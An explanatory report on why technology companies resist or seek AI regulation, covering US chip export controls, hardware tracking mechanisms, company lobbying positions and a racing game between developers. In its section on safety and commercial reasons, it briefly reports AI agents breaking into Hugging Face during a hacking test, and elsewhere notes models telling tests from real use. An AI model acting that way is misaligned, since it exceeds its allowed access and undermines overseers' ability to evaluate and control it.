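# Why the technology industry resists AI regulation, and what that means for controls built on chips

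## The companies, chips and rules in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Governments want them for economic growth and defence. Some governments also want to restrain them, because they can help with cyberattacks or weapons research, and because a rival state may acquire the means to build its own. Technology companies have resisted much of this restraint, though the rules each company resists depend heavily on what it sells. In the United States, much of the argument is now about the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models.

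### Who is involved

The model developers are the companies best known to the public. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five of the largest were using at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and Epoch AI measures it in multiples of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, about 0.6 million. These figures are rough (the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with the American ones, and much of US chip policy aims to keep the best hardware away from them.

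AI developers can rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, at great expense. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had together shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Most of these companies design their chips but rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make them and join them to fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.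 They made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

Cloud companies buy chips in bulk, house them in data centres and rent out time on them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, though Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. One American example is CoreWeave, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists as a supplier to OpenAI. Others operate abroad, which has caused problems for US policy because a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in a third country.

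The groups overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents capacity to Anthropic and trains models that compete with Anthropic's. So "the industry" has no single position on most of the rules below, and a statement from one company is weak evidence of what the others want.

Governments are divided too. In Washington, the main office is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Commerce can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as a Reuters guide in The Standard explains, and several members of Congress from both parties want to change that. When the Senate put three chip bills into its version of the annual defence bill, the White House gave technical feedback and added its own provisions but did not endorse the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in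 defense bill* (2026). Abroad, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea matter because they host parts of the supply chain. The European Union matters because it regulates developers directly, and China matters because most of the American chip rules concern it.

### Training, inference and the number of chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds good values for the weights. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly where the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the pre-training stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and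 more human labour. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks it something.

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, and training and inference consist almost entirely of such arithmetic. Computation is measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the same survey, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at a precision common in training, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to finish a run of that size. Fifty thousand chips would need 23 days at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters don't sustain full speed. At the H100's release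 price of $34,000, those 50,000 chips would cost $1.7 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

Developers use many chips partly for speed and partly because frontier models are too big to fit on one chip or even a few. They split each model across chips that must constantly exchange partial results. Distance slows the exchange, so developers pack the chips into racks and wire them together. Researchers have had some success training models across separate sites, but the largest data centres have kept growing. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, the think tank IAPS cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips.

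Chips matter for running AI models as well as for training them. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference. A country that obtains chips can use them to build models, serve them to users, or both.

### Three kinds of rule

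People on every side of this debate use "AI regulation" for measures that have little in common. Some apply to developers, some to chip sales, and some to the chips themselves.

Duties on developers require the company that trains a model to, for example, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or admit outside auditors. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Some American states have passed similar laws, but in most places such practices are still voluntary; 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Such rules depend on what developers tell the regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent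 technical means of checking the training compute that companies report.

Export controls require government permission to send listed goods, here AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule goes well beyond the ordinary idea of an export. Chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their operator starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

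Export controls can change quickly. In April 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and it partly loosened them later that year. The Trump administration then allowed case-by-case sales to China of the stronger H200. A harder problem is diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them, because a licence governs only the sale. Chips are hard to track after they are sold, so estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

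The remaining kind of rule would build the control into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its server that reports on or limits how the chip is used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is an influential account of the idea. One example it gives is an operating licence, under which a security module would stop the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital key. Much of the technology already exists for other purposes. iPhones block unauthorised applications by similar means, and Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. However, these commercial versions do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory.

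Mechanisms that only report on chips are milder than those that can disable them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to come with a way to track their location or check inventory, but it would not let anyone switch a chip off. A register of who owns which chip is milder still and needs no change to the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such a register as highly feasible within a year.

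Hardware-enabled mechanisms are also more a way to enforce other rules than an alternative to them, since somebody still has to decide what the chip should enforce. A location check helps to enforce an export control, and a chip that could verify the size of a training run would help to enforce a duty on developers.

### Two claims

The first of the two claims in this dispute is that regulation would slow AI progress, and with it economic growth and national strength. President Trump voiced a broad version on 3 December 2026, when he signed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that Trump blamed "red tape, regulation and endless litigation" for holding back American development, and noted that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while the United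 States had built one. His complaint about construction may well be right, but it is almost no evidence of whether publishing a safety plan delays a model. A rule can hold up a power station, cost a chipmaker its sales in a foreign market or take up a research team's time, and evidence about one of these effects does not carry over to the others.

The second claim is that governments can govern chips now, while nobody can yet reliably read the inside of a model. The part about models is fairly well supported. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line; training finds the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model's inner workings as poorly understood. Testing from the outside is an imperfect substitute, because results before release do not reliably predict what a model does in real use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.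 Chips look much easier to govern. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, called them scarce, expensive and trackable. Fewer than two dozen plants could make the advanced ones, and each chip already carried a unique number that was hard to remove.

Officials can count and license chips today, but they cannot yet buy a chip that measures its own training run in a way a hostile owner could not fake. Ansari places such mechanisms among the least mature of the 20 that the paper assesses. In 2024 the think tank itself estimated that they would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop. Knowing where a chip is also does not reveal what a model trained on it can do. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that control over compute is only as useful as the standards it serves, and that setting those standards is a hard problem of its own.

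The two claims are compatible. Someone who thinks safety duties would slow American developers may favour chip controls because they slow Chinese ones. The Trump administration has taken roughly this position, reducing procedural requirements for builders at home while asking officials to explore location checks on chips abroad.

### Timeline

- **7 October 2022:** BIS announces the first broad US controls on advanced AI chips for China, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
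- **17 October 2023:** BIS reinforces those controls with two further rules, which it later revised in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorts countries into tiers.
- **May 2025:** BIS says that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) recounts. In the same month Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act.
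- **July 2025:** The White House AI Action Plan calls for work on location verification for advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.
- **December 2025:** Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence, software that can show customers which country their chips are in, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).
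- **March 2026:** The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes it, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS releases its rule on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
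- **30 November 2026:** Nvidia says that it will require some neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.
- **3 December 2026:** Senator Tim Scott gives the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the final defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has still to pass the package.

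## What AI companies, chipmakers and cloud firms stand to lose from regulation

AI developers sell access to their models, so they lose money when a rule delays a release. Chipmakers lose sales when a rule takes away buyers. Cloud companies have spent heavily on chips and lose money if they cannot rent them out. Most of these companies would also gain from some rule that hurts one of the others.

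### Model developers

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models by subscription and by usage, which they measure in tokens, small chunks of text. Token prices fall quickly. On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2026, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said they had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A new model therefore probably earns its best margins in the months before rivals match it, and a rule that delays its release shortens that period. If a model would otherwise stay ahead for six months, a mandatory one-month test would remove a sixth of that period if only its developer had to take the test, and much less if every rival had to wait too.

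The sums at stake are large. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Of the rules now under discussion, a government power to block a model's release could cost a developer the most, because the developer would already have paid for the training run. Publishing a safety plan mainly takes staff time. Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, would save developers money by replacing several sets of duties with one. Chip controls cost OpenAI and Anthropic very little directly, because neither sells chips, and the controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with them.

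### Cloud companies

Most of the largest technology companies are spending more on data centres than they earn. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their forecasts of capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. A paper by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, summarised in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), covers Oracle instead of SpaceX. Its five companies together had $187 billion of operating cash left after capital spending in 2025, but expect a shortfall of $93 billion in 2026.

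Data centres financed this way have to earn money soon. If Amazon's $220 billion bought only equipment that lasts five years, each idle month would waste about $3.7 billion. The real figure is lower, since buildings last longer than chips. For now there is little risk of equipment sitting idle. Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. A cloud company in such a market can easily replace a tenant it has to turn away. The November rule on remote access is a much bigger problem for data centres in third countries that built their business around Chinese tenants.

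Export controls may even help American cloud firms, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China become available to other buyers. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that Nvidia lobbied against, would have given American customers the legal right to buy these chips first.

Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Those investments give Amazon a second stake in rules on AI developers. Meta does not rent out its chips, so if a rule delayed its models, it would have no obvious way to earn money from the chips left idle.

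### What Nvidia has at stake in China

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* divides data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of the total. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped those shipments and tells investors to expect no revenue from China. It is hard to see from these numbers alone why Nvidia spent years fighting export controls.

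The figure is small partly because of the controls. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that China could be a $50 billion opportunity growing at 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). At that rate it would be worth $75 billion in 2026, or about 16% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace. Huang was campaigning for access at the time, so the estimate may be generous. China also limits imports to encourage its companies to use domestic processors, so lifting the American controls would not be enough to bring in the $75 billion. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

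Short supply also limits what a chipmaker loses. Kress said that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded what it could make. A company in that position can usually sell a chip to someone else if a rule blocks the first buyer. The H20 was an exception because it was made only for China. When restrictions blocked its sale in April 2025, Nvidia had no other buyers and wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, as Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025) recounts. Much of that loss arose because the rule allowed no grace period for existing orders.

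Southeast Asia may now matter more to Nvidia's sales than China does. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented computing power. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. The size of that impact is unclear. Nvidia's revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, but much of it comes from places the rule does not cover.

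Nvidia also helps to finance its customers. It has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that entitle it to part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Its guarantees of other companies' obligations could cost it up to $118 billion, $105 billion of which relates to one data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If regulation slowed data-centre construction, Nvidia could lose sales and also have to cover some of its customers' debts.

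Chipmakers could also lose the trust of foreign customers. After the Chip Security Act was introduced in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches (functions that let someone disable a chip remotely). Transformer correctly points out that the location checks under discussion do not need a kill switch, but a foreign government choosing between Nvidia and Huawei may not care about the distinction. Nvidia worries that buyers will avoid any chip they suspect of sending information to the US government, which could affect its sales everywhere outside the United States.

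AMD has a similar interest on a smaller scale. Since January 2026, its MI325X has been subject to the same licensing policy as Nvidia's H200, which caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. A rule requiring developers to publish safety plans would do little harm to either chipmaker unless it also led developers to buy fewer chips.

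### Why companies fight some rules and ask for others

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups are hard to organise. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and give 300 million people a benefit worth $100 each. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But each company could justify a large lobbying budget to save $2 billion, while hardly anyone would campaign for $100, especially since people who didn't campaign would get the benefit too. Olson's theory predicts that the companies will often win.

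Chip controls fit this pattern well, because a few sellers bear the cost and the whole country shares whatever security the controls provide. Olson also argued that the largest member of a group tends to pay for most of the lobbying while smaller members benefit for free. The H200 decision looks like an example. Financial Express reports that it followed months of lobbying by Huang, and AMD received the same terms. The theory explains December 2026 less well, when Nvidia was close to losing on three bills at once. Olson's argument works best when the public is paying little attention, and by then a scandal around Huang had put chip exports in the news.

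George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as granting subsidies, limiting new entrants, hindering substitutes and fixing prices. In one test, Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for lorries in the early 1930s were looser where many farmers had lorries and where road competition threatened the railways less. In AI, a licence to train large models would keep out entrants. Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would weaken a substitute for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. When developers called for rules in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance voiced a suspicion much like Stigler's, comparing their request to "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging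 the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large developer sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $8 on each, for a profit of $200. A rule adds 50 cents to its unit cost and $2 to a smaller rival's. The rival has to charge more or leave the market, and the market price rises to $11. If the large developer still sells 100 units, it makes $2.50 on each, for a profit of $250. It gains whenever the price rises by more than its unit cost does, as long as its sales don't fall.

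Regulation can favour large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, and 10% from one with $500 million. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses Anthropic of seeking this advantage, arguing that the company, unlike a ten-person start-up, can afford the staff to handle complex rules.

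*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory testing only for models above a compute threshold. If the threshold is anywhere near today's largest training runs, a ten-person start-up will not reach it and will be exempt. The rule would burden mid-sized developers most, because they can afford to train models above the threshold but would notice the cost of testing. Open-weight developers would face a further difficulty, since Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

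A large developer's potential gains from regulation are also limited. Driving out small rivals raises prices only if those rivals were keeping prices down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely with one another, and a rule that burdens all three equally would not end that competition. A large developer would more plausibly gain from driving out cheap Chinese and open-weight models.

### A race between two developers

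Developers often say they would slow down if their rivals did too. A simple game shows how this can be true even of a company that cares only about its own results. Developers A and B each choose either to restrain themselves, by testing longer and releasing later, or to race. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
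| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a rule binds only A. A has to restrain itself while B races, so A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 5. A will fight this rule. A rule that binds both raises each payoff from 1 to 3, so both should support it. A would like a rule that binds only B even better, because A's payoff would then be 5. So when a developer calls for regulation, it matters a great deal who the proposed rule would cover.

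The rule also needs a large enough penalty. If racing carries a fine of *f*, a developer whose rival shows restraint gets 5 − *f* by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. A developer whose rival races gets 1 − *f* by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Any fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice in both cases. With a fine between 1 and 2, racing is better only against a rival that shows restraint, so one developer will probably race and treat the fine as a business expense.

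Restraint can survive without a law if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to restrain until the other races, and then to race forever. Keeping the promise yields 3 every round. Breaking it yields 5 once and 1 in every later round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the promise is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Each developer must also be able to see whether the other is cheating. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, would help with that. But if the developers expect one burst of progress to settle the race for good, they value later rounds very little, and each does better by breaking the promise.

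A foreign developer outside the rule makes the rule less attractive to A and B. Suppose this developer always races, and takes business worth *x* from each of them if they hold back but cannot catch them if they race. Under the rule, A and B now get 3 − *x* each, so they prefer it to racing only if *x* is less than 2. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, in effect thinks that *x* is large. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that a federal agency for testing models would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

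Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but recommends a different policy. It warns that a close race with China would push companies to release models faster and make governments reluctant to impose safety rules. It therefore calls for tighter chip controls, which it says could help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the game, the controls reduce *x* and leave room for a safety rule at home.

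A chip seller's interests differ from those of all these developers. Suppose it earns 2 from each American developer that races and 1 from each that restrains. It earns 4 when both race and 2 when both restrain, so it loses from the rule that A and B both want. It also loses from export controls if it could otherwise have sold to the foreign developer. However, restraint may not reduce chip sales, because a developer that holds back a new model can use its chips to serve more customers with the old one.

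The result also depends on how bad racing is. Anyone who thinks accidents are unlikely might set the payoff when both race at 4 instead of 1, and then the rule makes both developers worse off. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei seems to be about that number. The game also leaves out customers, so the payoffs would look the same whether the gain from joint restraint came from fewer accidents or from higher prices. This is one reason to be wary of Amodei's request for antitrust waivers, which would let developers coordinate their pace without breaking competition law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the whole plan would produce a cartel.

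### Where the companies stand

Anthropic has asked for more regulation of developers than its main rivals have. In 2025 it backed laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers disclosure too weak. He proposes testing models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and letting the government block models that pose unacceptable risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic was already calling for stronger export controls on chips in March 2025, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, as Semafor reported.

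Other developers moved closer to Anthropic in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed that development should slow. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators and welcomed a federal safety framework, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and added that a handful of companies must not control the technology. He may be sincerely worried about concentrated power, but his position also suits a cloud company, which can rent capacity to many developers if many survive.

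Meta has been more hostile to developer rules, at least in Europe. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went beyond the AI Act.

Nvidia changed its position on chip controls in late 2026. Besides the tracking requirement it announced on 30 November, it promised physical inspections and supported a law to authorise the limits on remote access, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Standard calls this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. By then, Nvidia had little Chinese revenue left to protect and Congress was about to consider stricter measures, so the announcement is weak evidence that the company's views had changed.

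The table sets these positions side by side. Entries marked "inferred" rest on what the company sells and not on a statement.

| Company | Rules on developers | Controls on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory testing and a power to block releases | Wants tighter export controls |
| OpenAI | Welcomes a federal framework; will admit evaluators without one | Gains if Chinese rivals lack chips (inferred) |
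| Google | Hassabis agrees on a slower pace; signed the EU code | Divided, since it designs chips, rents them out and trains models (inferred) |
| Microsoft | Supports independent auditors; wants open and closed models to survive | At odds with Anthropic's call for stronger controls in 2025 |
| Meta | Refused to sign the EU code | Gains if more chips stay in the United States (inferred) |
| Amazon | Signed the EU code | Gains as a buyer of chips, may lose as a cloud company abroad (inferred) |
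| Nvidia | Little direct stake (inferred) | Long resisted export controls; now tracks some chips abroad and supports limits on remote access |
| AMD | Little direct stake (inferred) | Shares Nvidia's interest in sales to China (inferred) |

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A company can profit from a rule and still believe in it. Amodei recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller and had less to gain from a barrier to entry. Developers also have recent reasons to fear their own systems. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. Pauses like these cost money and are better evidence of concern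 than an essay is. However, TechRadar noted that none of the companies supporting Anthropic's proposal had named a future model that it would delay as part of it.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked to the press in September, would have overridden some state safety laws. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify this. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left states in charge of areas such as child protection and whistleblowing, and promised to revise the language on pre-emption. Regulatory capture would explain the draft, but so would compromise with Congress, since Cimino also said that some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation.

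Both sides of the chip dispute have serious security arguments. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Huang argues that China has about half of the world's AI researchers, that they should build on American technology, and that shutting out American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors. On the last point, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output in 2026 amounts to only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. This suggests that export controls have not yet created a strong rival, though it cannot show what China's industry will look like in ten years.

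The most convincing evidence of a company's sincerity would be support for a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. Limits on AI systems that improve themselves come fairly close to being such a rule, because they would restrict the leading developers first, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race. Anthropic's support for chip controls isn't evidence of this kind, because tighter controls would do it almost no harm.

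## Why governments both promote and restrain AI companies

The conflict between governments' hopes for AI companies and their fears about them is clearest in American policy on chip exports. The US government changed direction several times between January 2025 and November 2026 and gave an official reason each time.

### What governments want and what they fear

Governments promote AI companies partly for economic reasons. Data centres bring construction work, exports bring revenue, and politicians hope that AI will raise productivity in other industries. Governments are also customers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted faster construction of AI infrastructure and wider use of AI by federal agencies. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed both and also asked for strict export controls.

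Many governments want influence abroad too. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". A country whose banks and hospitals depend on American chips has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The same document warns that powerful AI could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance.

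Companies and governments agree easily about power stations, building permits and government contracts, but they disagree about who should be allowed to buy chips. A chipmaker earns much the same from a chip whoever buys it, while a government may want one buyer to have thousands and another to have none. The US government's desire for influence abroad makes the problem harder, because American companies can become the world's suppliers only if the government lets them sell.

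### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule put no limits on chip sales to 18 close allies. Buyers in most other countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 chips, which a country could double by signing a security agreement with the United States. Companies that met strict security standards had bigger allowances. A company based in an allied country could probably place hundreds of thousands of chips around the world, and one based elsewhere could buy up to 320,000 over two years. The rule also restricted transfers of the weights of advanced closed models, but not of published weights.

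The rule's stated purpose was to stop smuggling and keep frontier training in the United States. American data-centre builders stood to gain from limits on foreign capacity, and Anthropic used this as an argument for the rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), saying the caps would ensure that American firms built the new infrastructure in America. It even asked for a lower threshold, because 1,700 chips were worth about $40 million and a smuggler could repeatedly buy just under that number.

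Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia publicly called it a "regulatory morass" that would control technology already found in gaming PCs and weaken American competitiveness. The rule's exemption for small orders makes the point about gaming PCs less convincing. But Nvidia had good reason to worry about lost sales, because it earned more abroad than in the United States.

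On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

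Nvidia and its customers in those countries gained most from the withdrawal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to a letter from two Democrats quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The Diffusion Rule might also have allowed sales of that size, but they would probably have used up much of each country's cap.

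### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best that Chinese firms could legally buy. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to match. It began reviewing each application on its merits, whereas before it had presumed that it would refuse. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers.

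The US government collected its share through an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why BIS required the chips, made in Taiwan, to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way to China. Tang and Tran point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that this detour allowed the government to impose a tariff on them. A presidential proclamation of 14 January set a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for use there (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026).

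Trump said that the new policy on selling H200 chips to China would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He also argued that sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration tried to reassure critics by stressing that the chips were generations behind the latest technology. The last two arguments can both be true only if the H200 is worse than the newest American chips but better than what Huawei can supply, in which case it also adds to what Chinese developers can do. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch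 Act, which would let Congress block such sales.

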